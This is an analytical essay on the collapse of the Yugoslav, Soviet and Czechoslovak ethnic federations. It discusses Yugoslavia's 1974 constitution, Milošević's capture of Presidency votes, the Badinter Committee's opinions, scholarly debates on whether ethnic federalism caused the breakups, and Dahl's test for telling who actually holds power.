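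The historian Serhii Plokhy points out that Ukrainians declared their own republic in 1917, before there was a Soviet one. They declared it independent in January 1918, while Lenin's troops were invading. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also left the Russian Empire, which had no union republics and recognized no right to secede.

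## How far Yugoslavia's federal institutions were already real

By the 1970s Yugoslavia's republics were using their formal rights against the federal government in Belgrade, which the Soviet republics could not do against Moscow until the late 1980s. It is therefore doubtful that the Yugoslav federation was a facade in the same sense as the Soviet one. Communists ran the federation and banned other parties, but they argued with each other in public, and a federal law could fail because one republic's delegates opposed it.

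Josip Broz Tito's communist Partisans won control of Yugoslavia in the Second World War, after fighting the occupying armies and rival Yugoslav forces. They organised it as six republics: Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Serbia, Montenegro and Macedonia. Serbia also contained two autonomous provinces, Vojvodina and Kosovo. Burazer (2015) explains in *From Segmentation to Dissolution* that five recognised nations each received a republic as a homeland. Serbs, Croats and Muslims shared the sixth republic, Bosnia, and the state recognised the Muslims as a sixth nation in the 1960s.

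### The constitution of 1974

The 1974 constitution (in English on Wikisource as *Constitution of Yugoslavia (1974)*) created a federal parliament with two chambers. The Chamber of Republics and Provinces had 88 delegates, twelve from each republic's assembly and eight from each province's, who had to represent their assembly's position. The chamber needed the votes of all eight delegations to pass measures on the economic plan, the currency, foreign trade, price controls and the size of the federal budget. Slovenia, with fewer than two million people, could therefore block a measure that all the others wanted.

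The federation had ways round a deadlock. If the delegations could not agree on a budget, the previous year's stayed in force. On other urgent matters, the federal government could ask the Presidency, the collective head of state, to approve a temporary law, which two-thirds of the delegates could pass for up to a year. If the bill won only a simple majority, the Presidency could put it into force on its own. Hughes writes that any one delegation could paralyse the parliament. The temporary-law procedure weakened this veto, but a delegation could still stop the chamber by staying away, because the chamber could decide nothing unless all eight delegations attended.

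The Presidency also commanded the armed forces. Each republic and province chose one member, and the head of the Party, the League of Communists, held a ninth seat until constitutional amendments removed it in 1988. The members took turns as chairman for a year each. The constitution required them only to reconcile their views and left voting to the Presidency's own rules, although Hughes says they had to be unanimous. By 1991, most decisions needed only five of the eight votes.

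Each republic also had its own League of Communists, which from the late 1960s held its congress before the federal one and chose its own leaders. Hughes describes these leaderships as turning into semi-independent fiefdoms. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, Yugoslavia created territorial defence forces to resist an occupier from local bases. The republics paid for these forces and largely commanded them, whereas no Soviet republic had troops of its own.

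### Tito's power to overrule

Tito could still overrule all of these bodies. In December 1971 he forced out Croatia's leaders, who had tolerated a nationalist movement and wanted Croatia to keep more of the foreign currency it earned. In October 1972 he did the same to Serbia's leaders, although most of the speakers at the meeting he called supported them. Constitutional amendments had strengthened the republics only months before the first purge, but the new rights did not protect the leaders, because Tito acted through the Party and had the army behind him.

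The 1974 constitution let parliament elect Tito President of the Republic for an unlimited term, which made him commander of the armed forces and chair of the Presidency. The view that the federal institutions were a facade therefore fits part of the system, since the republics' formal rights could not stop Tito on matters he cared about. On most other matters he left the republics to bargain, and outcomes depended on who could withhold consent.

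Tito died in May 1980, and the Presidency took over as the constitution provided. Its members had his legal powers, but none could make the others agree. The country owed about $20 billion abroad, and the republics disagreed over who should keep foreign currency and who should repay the debt. Inflation passed 1,000 per cent in 1989. Šturanović (2024), in *Federalizam po Ustavu SFRJ iz 1974. godine*, concludes that the consensus rule gave the republics and provinces a veto that blocked decisions. Guzina, in *The Self-Destruction of Yugoslavia*, also places the mechanism of self-destruction in the federal institutions.

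These explanations may make the collapse look more certain than it was. The vetoes already existed in the 1970s and 1980s, yet Hayden (2024) recalls in *Re-Introducing Yugoslavia* that the country then seemed a stable success compared with many others in Europe, some of which had only just stopped being dictatorships.

Oddly, a communist elite built such a weak centre, and the political scientist Dejan Jović thinks ideology explains why. Jović (1999), in *The breakdown of elite ideological consensus*, accepts that the breakup had many causes but says the main one was the elite's gradual loss of a shared ideology over the preceding fifteen years. In his later book *Yugoslavia*, he argues that decentralisation came mainly from the Marxist belief that the state should give way to a self-managing society, and less from ethnic politics. Edvard Kardelj, Tito's chief theorist, led the commission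 that coordinated the drafting of the new constitution.

The speech presenting the final draft to parliament supports Jović's account. In it, Mijalko Todorović, the president of the Federal Assembly, spoke at length about workers' control over the products of their labour and warned against a return to "statism". Still, an official speech would probably have done so whatever the drafters wanted, and workers' self-management does not require a veto for every republic. But Jović's account does explain why leaders who could have rebuilt the centre in the 1970s left it weak, because many of them saw its weakness as progress. When they stopped sharing that belief, they had neither a common aim nor Tito to settle their disputes.

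### Milošević and the four votes

Serbia's leaders had a grievance that the other republics did not share. The provinces of Kosovo and Vojvodina took part in Serbia's decisions and could veto changes to its constitution, while Serbia could do little inside the provinces without their consent. In Kosovo, where more than three-quarters of the people were Albanian, Serbs complained of persecution. Slobodan Milošević, who won control of the Serbian party in 1987, took up their complaint.

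Slobodan Milošević targeted the existing offices one at a time. His supporters organised mass rallies that forced Vojvodina's leaders to resign in October 1988 and Montenegro's in January 1989. Kosovo's Albanian leaders lost their posts in November 1988. In March 1989, with tanks outside the building, the Kosovo assembly approved amendments that gave up most of the province's autonomy. Serbia dissolved the assembly in July 1990.

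Serbia let Kosovo and Vojvodina keep their seats in the federal Presidency, each with a full vote, but Belgrade now decided who held them. These seats are the clearest facades in the Yugoslav case. Together with Serbia's and Montenegro's seats, they gave Milošević four votes out of eight. If he had abolished them, he would have had two out of six. Controlling the seats was useful only because the Presidency still made real decisions.

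Boris Yeltsin's Russia tried to get rid of the Soviet centre, while Milošević's Serbia tried to take over the Yugoslav one. In *Nationalism, myth, and the state in Russia and Serbia* (2015), the sociologist Veljko Vujačić asks why Russia's elites accepted borders that left twenty-five million Russians in other states. In his answer, set out in the Wilson Center's *One Hypothesis on the Different Outcomes of Soviet and Yugoslav State Collapse*, he accepts that institutions mattered. Yeltsin had to build a base against a powerful central government, but the Yugoslav centre "barely existed by the 1980s", so Serbia's leaders wanted to rebuild it. Serbia, unlike Russia, also stood to lose economically from a breakup.

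Vujačić adds that Serbs and Russians remembered their states differently. Many Serbs saw Yugoslavia as their own state, for which they had made the greatest sacrifices in two world wars, and they remembered what Serbs had suffered in the fascist Croatian state of the 1940s. Many Russians remembered the labour camps and felt that the Soviet state had oppressed them. He offers this as a hypothesis, and two countries are too few to test it properly. It does help explain why so many people came to rallies that Milošević's officials had arranged, and why some Serbs were willing to fight over the borders.

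### Four against four

The Party broke up before the state did. At a congress of the League of Communists in Belgrade in January 1990, delegates voted down one Slovene proposal after another for a looser party. The Slovenes walked out, and the Croats refused to continue without them. Nothing replaced the Party, which Tito had used to make the republics obey.

All six republics held competitive elections in 1990, beginning with Slovenia in April and ending with Serbia and Montenegro in December. Yugoslavia never held a competitive federal election. The republics' new leaders could therefore say that voters had chosen them, but the federal prime minister, Ante Marković, could not. Hughes cites the political scientists Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan, who argue that holding regional elections before national ones tends to strengthen secessionists.

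By the end of 1990 the republics were taking control of money and weapons. That December, Serbia's parliament secretly authorised issuing more than a billion dollars' worth of dinars without the federal bank's permission. The federal army had begun collecting the territorial defence forces' weapons in May. Croatia lost almost all of its stock, but Slovenia kept some of its weapons and trained a new force around them.

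Even if each half of the federation had voted as a bloc, neither could have carried any of the decisions in this table. Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Macedonia together could have passed some statutes in parliament's other chamber, the Federal Chamber, where they had 120 of the 220 delegates and a simple majority was normally enough.

| Decision | Votes needed | Serbia, Montenegro, Vojvodina, Kosovo | Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia, Macedonia |
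|---|---|---|---|
| Law on the currency, foreign trade or price controls | 8 delegations | 4 | 4 |
| Temporary law passed by the Chamber of Republics and Provinces | 59 of 88 delegates | 40 | 48 |
| Temporary law put into force by the Presidency | 45 delegates and 5 Presidency votes | 40 and 4 | 48 and 4 |
| Order to the army | 5 Presidency votes | 4 | 4 |

The Presidency's two blocs did not always vote together, and Bosnia and Macedonia kept looking for a compromise. In March 1991 the generals asked the Presidency to declare a state of emergency, which would have let them disarm the new Croatian and Slovene forces. Bogić Bogićević, the member for Bosnia and himself a Serb, refused to provide the fifth vote. Kosovo's member, Riza Sapunxhiu, also voted against in the end, and Serbia's parliament replaced him with someone it could rely on. The generals had the tanks to act without the Presidency's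 approval, but they did not.

Men with enough force to ignore a vote accepted a result they disliked, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the federation was only a facade. They may have doubted that conscripts from every republic would follow an illegal order. If so, the legal form still mattered because, as Dicey argued, anyone who breaks the rules needs many others to break them too.

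Croatia's member, Stjepan Mesić, was due to take the chair of the federal presidency on 15 May 1991. The four members whom Serbia controlled withheld their votes, so he got only four of the five he needed. This left Yugoslavia without a head of state and its army without a commander-in-chief. The chair was still empty on 25 June, when Slovenia and Croatia declared independence after large majorities had voted for it in referendums. The army moved to retake Slovenia's border posts, but Slovene police and territorial defence units blocked the roads and surrounded the barracks, and the fighting ended after ten days. Mediators from the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, secured Mesić's election and persuaded the two republics to suspend their declarations for three months. The republics confirmed the declarations on 8 October.

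Yugoslav politicians had spent years learning to block and bargain under the federal rules. In 1991 each side used those rules to stop the other, and the federal institutions deadlocked. Soviet institutions, by contrast, had long been dormant, and Estonia's deputies discovered only in 1988 that their assembly could act on its own.

In early October 1991, with war under way in Croatia, the four Presidency members on Serbia's side began to meet without the others and claimed to act as the whole Presidency. For the first time, the Presidency as a whole was a facade, and Serbia's leaders made its decisions.

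### The Badinter Committee

In August 1991, the European Community created an arbitration committee of the heads of five countries' constitutional courts, chaired by Robert Badinter of France. The committee first had to decide whether Yugoslavia still existed. Serbia argued that some republics were seceding from a state that continued without them, which would have let Serbia and Montenegro keep Yugoslavia's legal identity. The other republics replied that the whole state was breaking up and that all six republics were its equal successors.

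Pellet's *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee* reprints the committee's first three answers. In November 1991 the committee found that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution". It treated a state's existence as a question of fact, and the provisions of its constitution as "mere facts". It reasoned that a federation exists only while the federal bodies represent the member units and wield effective power. It found that the Presidency, the government and the army no longer represented the units, and that the authorities could not enforce a ceasefire. This test is close to asking whether an institution's formal power still matches its effective power, although the committee also asked whether the institution represented the member units.

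The committee's second opinion, in January 1992, held that the Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia were entitled to minority rights and that the republics might agree to let them choose Serbian nationality, but that their right to self-determination could not change the borders. The third opinion held that the boundaries between republics became international frontiers protected by law, unless the states concerned agreed to move them. The committee relied on *uti possidetis*, the principle that had turned colonial boundaries in Latin America and Africa into the frontiers of new states. It also cited two paragraphs of Article 5 of the Yugoslav constitution, which barred changes to a republic's territory without its consent.

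Radan (2000), in *Post-Secession International Borders*, rejects both reasons. The committee quoted a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice on the need to protect new states from "fratricidal struggles", but left out the words that followed, which tied those struggles to the withdrawal of a colonial power. It also ignored the rest of Article 5, which made Yugoslavia's territory indivisible and let its outer border change only if every republic and province agreed. Radan argues that republics that broke those paragraphs could hardly claim the protection of the others. The LSE's *How the Badinter Commission on Yugoslavia laid the roots for Crimea's secession* takes the appeal to the constitution as a sign that the judges were unsure of their principle. They had given the constitution less weight six weeks earlier.

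Radan also reports that no legal document had ever fixed the borders between the republics. The inner circle of the Communist Party, which held effective power, decided them informally after the Second World War. More than forty years later, they became frontiers under international law.

Radan is probably right about the law, but it is less clear what the committee should have done instead. Malcolm Shaw, an international lawyer whom Radan criticises, defends the rule because it gives new states a stable territory when they are most vulnerable. Radan answers that the rule prolonged the wars because large Serb minorities rejected the frontiers. Lord Owen, one of the later peace negotiators, called the refusal to discuss the frontiers a folly. But the two sides had not agreed on any other frontier either, and in Bosnia, where Serbs, Croats and Muslims lived intermixed, any new frontier would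 still have left large minorities.

Woźnica (2025) asks whether the committee merely served to legitimise what Community governments wanted for political reasons. The order of events partly supports this suspicion. Germany recognised Slovenia and Croatia in December 1991, before the committee had reported on either. In January the committee found that Slovenia and Macedonia met all the conditions for recognition, and it had a reservation about Croatia's protection of minorities. The Community recognised Slovenia and Croatia at once but delayed recognising Macedonia because Greece objected to its name. The committee turned down Bosnia because it had not held a referendum. Most Bosnian Serbs boycotted the vote that followed, and full-scale war began in April 1992, as the Community recognised the new state.

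### Kosovo

Article 5 of Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution protected the provinces as well as the republics, so nobody could lawfully change Kosovo's territory without its consent. Kosovo had also had its own assembly, a veto in the federal parliament and a seat in the Presidency. But the Badinter Commission's third opinion dealt only with republics, and the European Community had invited only republics to apply for recognition. When Kosovo's Albanians voted for independence in an unofficial referendum in September 1991, only Albania recognised the result.

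Kosovo's lower rank came from communist doctrine, which reserved republics for nations whose homeland was in Yugoslavia. The Albanians counted as a "nationality" because they had their own state next door. In 1981 they outnumbered the Montenegrins, who had a republic, by about three to one. Like Chechnya, Kosovo had most of what a new state needs but lacked the required formal rank.

The Albanians also no longer controlled the offices that might have represented them. Serbia had appointed Kosovo's member of the Presidency and dissolved the province's assembly, and Kosovo's official bodies answered to Belgrade. Deputies from the dissolved assembly met secretly in September 1990 and adopted a constitution. Most of Kosovo's people followed leaders who had no formal power, and through the 1990s Albanians paid voluntary taxes to an unofficial government that ran schools and clinics in private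 houses.

After a war in 1998 and 1999 and almost nine years under United Nations administration, Kosovo declared independence in February 2008. About a hundred states have recognised it within the borders of the old province, but Serbia has not.

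## Whether ethnic federalism caused the breakups or only shaped them

Hughes counts 24 internationally recognised states that replaced the communist federations of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. All except Kosovo had been republics of the highest rank. The three federations practised ethnofederalism, meaning they assigned their units to named nationalities, and many scholars have concluded that this system destroyed them.

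Ethnic federalism may have caused the breakups, so that centralised states with the same peoples and the same crises would have survived. It may instead have determined which peoples could leave once the states were failing, or only where the new borders ran. Someone who thinks Gorbachev's reforms would have broken up the Soviet Union under any constitution can still accept that the republics' boundaries became the new frontiers.

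### Three federations and six unitary states

Communist Eastern Europe, including the Soviet Union, had nine states, and Hughes classes six as unitary and three as federal. All three federations broke up. None of the unitary states did, though East Germany disappeared by joining West Germany. If federalism had made no difference and all nine states had been equally likely to break up, the chance that the three that did would be exactly the three federations is 1 in 84.

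Valerie Bunce argued in *Subversive Institutions* that communist rulers built the institutions that later weakened them. She attributes the timing of the breakups to the transition to democracy. Once elections were free, a politician in Slovenia or Estonia could win an office that already had a staff, a budget and a territory. The political scientist Carol Skalnik Leff called this a "basic strategic advantage" that minorities in unitary states did not have.

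The figure of 1 in 84 overstates the evidence, because the nine countries were not equally at risk. Communist governments set up federations where several large nations already lived. Slovaks made up nearly a third of Czechoslovakia's population, while Hungarians, Romania's largest minority, made up about 7 per cent of Romania's. A country with a second nation as large as the Slovaks is more likely to split under any constitution. This selection problem affects every test of ethnic federalism. If governments give units to nations that are already strong, a later breakup along the lines of those units could be due to the units or to the nations' existing strength.

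Hughes also doubts that the federal form was the main cause. The federations lasted for decades, even after Stalin, when the authorities used much less force, so he infers that many people accepted the arrangement. A defender of Bunce can answer that the Soviet republics could not endanger the Union while the Party made their decisions, but this does not apply to Yugoslavia, where the republics were using their vetoes in the 1970s and the federation lasted a decade after Tito's death.

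Hughes thinks leadership mattered more than Bunce allows. He finds it implausible that the federations would have collapsed if Gorbachev had not been in power and Tito had still been alive. He is probably right about when they collapsed. But Gorbachev's reforms set off a crisis that discredited communist rule in most of the region, and the unitary states lost their communist governments without splitting.

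Events in one country also encouraged people in others. Hughes cites Mark Beissinger's *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002), which found that most mass protests of the period concerned national and ethnic grievances, not democracy. Beissinger described the protests as a tide, in which one movement's success made the next more likely to try.

*The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001* (Wimmer and Feinstein 2010) supports the idea of a tide with data from a much longer period. The study covers 145 territories that are countries today, from 1816 until each became a nation-state. Wimmer and Feinstein estimate that each nation-state created in the same empire during the previous five years multiplied a territory's odds of becoming one in a given year by about 1.13, so five would nearly double the odds. A new nation-state next door multiplied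 them by about 1.7, and a war in the territory during the previous year by about 1.6. In their account, nation-states appear when nationalists gain strength against a weakening regime, and federal units have no special role.

Some republics also had a financial motive to leave that did not depend on the constitution. In the late 1980s Slovenia had 8.4 per cent of Yugoslavia's population and produced 16.8 per cent of its output, so its output per person was twice the average. Its leaders wanted to pay less into the federal budget. Hughes sees similar resentments in Lombardy, which had no federal status within Italy.

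Why a federation collapses is a separate question from whether its collapse is violent. According to Hughes, Bunce contrasted the peaceful breakups of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union with the violent one in Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia's long decentralisation made deadlock more likely after Tito, and its Serb-dominated federal army was prepared to intervene to save the state. Hughes objects that Russians dominated the Soviet army and the KGB, which used force in Georgia, Azerbaijan and Lithuania but never acted decisively to save the Union. He also treats the later wars in Chechnya and Tajikistan as products of the Soviet collapse, which makes it hard to call that collapse peaceful. So one nation's control of the army can't be the whole explanation. The contrast between Yeltsin and Milošević suggests that the aims of that nation's leaders mattered too.

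Hughes adds that attempts to abolish ethnic autonomy caused several of the conflicts, including those in Georgia, Moldova and Kosovo. *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015), by Lars-Erik Cederman and co-authors, reached a compatible result by comparing ethnic groups around the world since the Second World War. Governments often grant autonomy to groups that have already rebelled, which makes autonomy look dangerous, so the study separated groups with a history of conflict from those without one. Without earlier conflict, autonomy made an outbreak less likely. After a conflict, autonomy alone could be too little and too late, but it could still help if the group also gained a share of power in the central government. These results concern armed conflict, but a state can also break up peacefully, as Czechoslovakia did.

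### Czechoslovakia's veto

Czechoslovakia became a federation of two republics in October 1968, after the Soviet-led invasion. The Czech republic was 94 per cent Czech, counting Moravians, and the Slovak republic was 86 per cent Slovak, so few Czechs or Slovaks lived in the other's republic. They had little territory to fight over, which may explain the peaceful breakup better than anything about the army.

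The federation law protected Slovaks from being outvoted. By 1990 the federal parliament had 300 deputies in two chambers, and in one chamber each republic had 75 seats. Constitutional changes needed three-fifths of each republic's group, or 45 votes, so 31 deputies in either group could block one. Other important laws needed a majority of each group, so 38 deputies could block those. The veto had no practical effect while the Communist Party told both groups how to vote, but free elections in 1990 made it usable.

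Václav Klaus, the federal finance minister, pushed through rapid market reforms and cut subsidies to Slovakia. These changes hit Slovakia harder because it had more of the obsolete arms factories and raw-material industries, and unemployment rose. In the June 1992 elections, Klaus's party won in the Czech republic and Vladimír Mečiar's party won in Slovakia. Slovak deputies could then block Klaus's programme. Mečiar wanted a sovereign Slovakia within a common state, which Klaus considered a contradiction. The two men negotiated a separation, which took effect on 1 January 1993. There was no referendum, and most Czechs and most Slovaks would have preferred to keep the federation.

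In Czechoslovakia, the federal form probably helped cause the collapse. In a unitary state, Slovak parties would have held less than a third of the seats and could have been outvoted, and there would have been no Slovak government to negotiate an exit that most voters did not want. Hughes is generally sceptical of blaming federalism, but still calls the Slovak veto the principal cause of Klaus's frustration in 1992.

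A unitary state might have had a different crisis, however. Slovak politicians had pressed for the federation in 1968 because they resented government from Prague, and that resentment could have produced a stronger independence movement if Prague had refused. Even with the veto, Klaus and Mečiar might have compromised. The Czechoslovak case is better evidence against a mutual veto between two partners than against ethnic federalism itself.

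### A republic large enough to rival the centre

The Czech republic had about two-thirds of Czechoslovakia's people. Hale (2004), in *Divided We Stand*, argues that a unit of that size is what makes an ethnic federation fragile. He calls a unit a core ethnic region if it has more than half of the country's population, or a share at least 20 percentage points larger than the next largest unit's.

The government of a core region can claim to speak for much of the country, which gives officials a second authority to obey. Yeltsin's Russian government used this position against the Soviet state banks by telling local managers they could own their branches if they registered with a new Russian central bank. Smaller nations also distrust the centre's promises because the core region might force the centre to break them. People in the core region can easily imagine a country without the other nations,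 since their region already has borders and a government.

Hale listed the ethnic federations since 1945 that were at least partly free and held regional elections, leaving out small island states. He counted a federation as collapsed if the central government lost more than half of its minority units for a year or more, or if a civil war of at least a year suspended normal government across the country.

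| Federations | Collapsed | Gave up ethnic federalism but held together | Still ethnic federations in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a core ethnic region (14) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Without one (13) | 0 | 2 | 11 |

The seven collapses were the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia, Nigeria's First Republic, Pakistan in 1971, and two short-lived West African unions, the Mali Federation and Senegambia. Events since 2004 have fitted the pattern fairly well. Montenegro left its union with Serbia in 2006 after voters approved independence (Griffiths 2024). This would probably count as an eighth collapse under Hale's rules. Ethiopia, which has no core region, had a civil war centred on Tigray from 2020 to 2022, but the federal government kept control of most of the country.

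The contrast in the table is less clear-cut than it looks. In any federation of two unequal units, the larger one has a majority and is a core region by definition. Half of Hale's fourteen cases were of this kind, including Czechoslovakia, Senegambia and the union of Serbia and Montenegro. His results may partly reflect the difficulty of any partnership between two governments when no third party can break a tie.

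Yugoslavia is a doubtful member of the group. Hale gives Serbia 42 per cent of the population and Croatia 20 per cent, which puts Serbia just over the threshold for a core region. But Serbia's figure includes Kosovo and Vojvodina, which had their own votes in the federation. Without them, Serbia had about a quarter of the population. It became a core region in practice only when Milošević took control of the provinces, which was already part of the crisis.

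Hale also counts the Soviet Union as an ethnic federation only from 1990, when the republics held competitive elections. This is reasonable if a republic with power only on paper can't endanger a state. But it leaves out more than sixty years of stability, so Hale's remark that no federation with a core region lasted even twenty years is weaker evidence than it seems.

Comparing a country with itself over time avoids some of these difficulties. When Nigeria became independent in 1960, its Northern Region had about 55 per cent of the population. Igbo leaders from the east, fearing northern domination, attempted a coup and later tried to secede as Biafra. Hundreds of thousands died in the civil war of 1967 to 1970. Yakubu Gowon, the military ruler, split the North into six states, and later governments divided the country further, into 37 units by Hale's count. Nigeria has since had more coups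 but no second collapse. The smaller states may explain this, but the army also ruled for much of that time, and the central government controlled the oil revenue.

Russia is the other such case, and Hale returned to it in a longer 2005 article. The new Russian Federation had 31 units for ethnic minorities, but its Russian majority lived mostly in 57 ordinary regions with no shared government. Some regional leaders complained about Moscow much as Yeltsin had complained about the Soviet centre, and a few declared sovereignty. Yeltsin could buy off some of them and punish others. Hale found no politician who proposed an independent country made up of only the ordinary regions.

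Hughes explains Russia's survival mainly by its population and geography. Ethnic Russians were 81.5 per cent of Russia's people in 1989, compared with 50.8 per cent of the Soviet Union's. They were the largest group in twelve of the twenty ethnic republics, most of which received more from the federal budget than they paid in. Tatarstan had no foreign border. Hale and Hughes would both have expected Russia to survive, so its survival doesn't show which of them is right. It does show that ethnic federalism alone is not enough to break up a state. Hale claims only that a core region makes a federation more vulnerable to shocks, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

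### Rank and independence

The evidence that federal rank decided which units could leave is much stronger than the evidence that ethnic federalism caused the breakups. The table uses Hughes's figures for the Soviet units in the late 1970s.

| Units | Number | Widely recognised as states today |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet union republics | 15 | 15 |
| Soviet autonomous republics, regions and areas | 38 | 0 |
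| Yugoslav republics | 6 | 6 |
| Yugoslav autonomous provinces | 2 | 1 (Kosovo, though many states refuse) |
| Czechoslovak republics | 2 | 2 |

According to the selection argument, the higher ranks went to the stronger nations. This is partly true, because Stalin's conditions for a union republic favoured places that could survive as states. Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians also had independent countries between the wars, and would probably have tried to regain independence whatever rank the Soviet Union had given them.

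But rank and national strength did not always go together. Tatarstan, with more than twice as many people as Estonia, stayed in Russia, while Turkmenistan and Kazakhstan became states. Hughes describes the nations and borders of Soviet Central Asia as largely artificial. The high rank of those two republics did not reflect strong independence movements, but it seems to have mattered a great deal in their becoming states.

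Roeder (2007) makes a similar argument about the whole world in *Where Nation-States Come From*. He calls a unit with its own territory and its own people a "segment-state", and describes independence as an administrative upgrade of such a unit. He estimates that there are seven to eight thousand potential nation-state projects, and almost all of the successful ones had a segment-state first.

An example with invented figures shows how the last finding can be misread. Suppose that 300 of 8,000 potential nations have their own unit, and that 100 nations become independent, 95 of them with units. The success rate is then 32 per cent for nations with a unit and less than 0.1 per cent for the rest. Now suppose that the researcher missed another 700 nations that had units but never became independent. The success rate for nations with a unit falls to 9.5 per cent. They are still far more likely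 to become independent than nations without one, but about nine in ten do not.

Wimmer and Feinstein found gaps in Roeder's dataset, which covers 336 units from 1901 to 2000. It includes the states of India but leaves out German states, American states and Swiss cantons, which had comparable autonomy. It also includes only three units of the Ottoman Empire, all of which broke away. Roeder therefore probably overstates how often autonomous units become countries, though not the share of new countries that were once autonomous units.

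In their own test, Wimmer and Feinstein found that a territory was no more likely to become a nation-state in a given year if its boundaries matched those of a province or an existing state. The estimated effect was slightly negative and could easily have been zero. But their 145 territories are all countries today, as they acknowledge, so Chechnya, Kurdistan and Tibet are missing. By 2001, 139 of the 145 had become nation-states. The test can therefore show whether being a province made independence come sooner to places that eventually got it, but not whether Estonia's rank helped it to succeed where Tatarstan failed.

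Rank could matter because it limits the precedent that a government sets when it lets a region go. Governments are usually thought to refuse secession, and often fight it, because one secession encourages others. Griffiths (2015), in *Between Dissolution and Blood*, argues that administrative categories let them release some regions with less risk of encouraging the rest. A region that is the only one of its type is much more likely to leave peacefully, and large states sometimes shed a whole category of units at once. Moscow conceded nothing in principle to the 38 units below the fifteen union republics when it let those republics go. Montenegro's departure in 2006 also fits the argument, since Serbia was the only other republic in the union and still refused to give up Kosovo, which it regarded as a province.

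Foreign governments also favoured top-level units when recognising new states. E-International Relations' *The State of Secession in International Politics* notes that decolonisation was open only to the top-level units of overseas empires, however arbitrarily the colonisers had created them. It also calls "dissolution" a questionable term that the international community used to distinguish the Soviet and Yugoslav republics legally from other secessions. The advantage of being a top-level unit therefore depended partly on which units other states chose to recognise.

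Federal rank was only one of the conditions for independence. *Introduction for Rethinking the End of Empire* lists prior legal autonomy alongside nationalist activism, the preferences of powerful states and the weakening of empires. Ukraine had been a union republic since 1922, but its rank did little to help it become independent until Moscow weakened.

### Old internal lines as new frontiers

The claim that the federations fixed the new borders is the best supported of the three. Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on the international borders that secession, partition and force created in the twentieth century. They found that these borders generally followed earlier administrative boundaries rather than ethnic lines or lines that were easy to defend.

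They explain this as the solution to two problems. In the short term, governments that prefer different lines have to agree on one, and delay is dangerous. Over the longer term, police, courts, customs officers and landowners on both sides all have to treat the same line as the border. An old boundary helps with both because it is a focal point, like Grand Central Station in Schelling's example. Later statistical work has found that borders of this type also become stable faster.

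Selection is also a problem here. In *Shaping states into nations*, a study of European borders since the nineteenth century, Müller-Crepon, Schvitz and Cederman (2025) argue that nationalism pushes governments to redraw borders along ethnic lines. A federation's internal boundaries may already follow such lines, so an international border that copies one could look administrative but have an ethnic origin. The journalist Emily Tamkin quotes researchers who warn that treating states and other political units as fixed risks "selection and reverse causality biases".

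The most informative cases are the places where ethnic boundaries and republic borders diverged. Narva stayed in Estonia despite its Russian-speaking majority. Serbs in Croatia took control of about a quarter of the republic and lost it in 1995. Bosnian Serbs fought for more than three years to leave Bosnia, but in the Dayton Agreement that ended the war they accepted its old external border and received 49 per cent of the territory as a self-governing part of the country.

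Force has since changed who controls some of the territory within these borders. For about thirty years Armenians held Nagorno-Karabakh, which had been an autonomous region of Soviet Azerbaijan. Not even Armenia formally recognised it as a state, and Azerbaijan retook it in 2023. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and still holds it, but most governments continue to treat the boundary that Moscow drew in 1954 as Ukraine's.

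## How to tell whether a formal decision-maker still decides

In March 1991 Yugoslavia's generals wanted a state of emergency, the Presidency refused, and the generals gave way. Anyone who knew about the meeting could tell that the Presidency had decided, because the two sides wanted different things. Such conflicts are rare. In most years a formal institution and the people who hold power behind it agree in public, so observers see only approvals. Constitutional compliance scores do not record who makes the decisions.

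### Dahl's test

In the 1950s, American social scientists disagreed about whether small elites ran the country's cities. The sociologist Floyd Hunter asked well-informed people in Atlanta to name its most powerful residents and concluded that a small group, mostly businessmen, ran the city. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, thought this method could only show who had a reputation for power. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Dahl (1958) warned that people can make the claim that "they" run things "virtually impossible to disprove". If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, a believer can say that hidden leaders control them, and then that others control those.

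Dahl proposed a stricter test, in which the researcher names the supposed rulers in advance so that nobody can add hidden ones later. She then collects a fair sample of important decisions on which those people wanted something different from the other groups involved, and counts how often they got their way. In Ostrey, she would look for votes on which Ada Pell and most of the councillors disagreed. A land sale that they all wanted would not show who held power, even if Pell had proposed it.

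Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) studied decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, to see whose proposals succeeded and who blocked other people's. Different people had the most influence in each area, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that success in proposing or blocking was only one of the book's six measures of influence, although critics concentrated on it. Dahl was probably too hard on Hunter's study of Atlanta, though. According to Who Rules America's *power structure research*, later studies of the city that looked at actual decisions as well as reputations supported Hunter.

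The test works well on the Irish Home Rule crisis. George V wanted an election before he signed the bill, Asquith did not, and none was held. It works badly on Augustus, because the surviving histories record so few open disagreements with the Senate. The sample also has to be fair. If Pell loses ten votes on street names and wins the only vote on the common, the ten-to-one count is misleading because the common matters more.

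### Disputes that never reach a vote

In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz objected that powerful people may be able to limit formal decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures. If nobody in Ostrey dares to propose a higher tax on the mill, the minutes will contain no dispute about it to count in Dahl's test.

A researcher can sometimes find an issue that never came up for decision by comparing similar places. *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), by Matthew Crenson, looked closely at two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel was by far the largest employer, waited until 1962. The company said little about the issue in public, but Crenson argued that its reputation for power was enough to discourage people in Gary from raising it. Steven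 Lukes later used the case as an example of domination. Baldwin objects that Lukes assumes cleaner air would not have led to job losses. If it would have, steelworkers may have had their own reasons to keep quiet.

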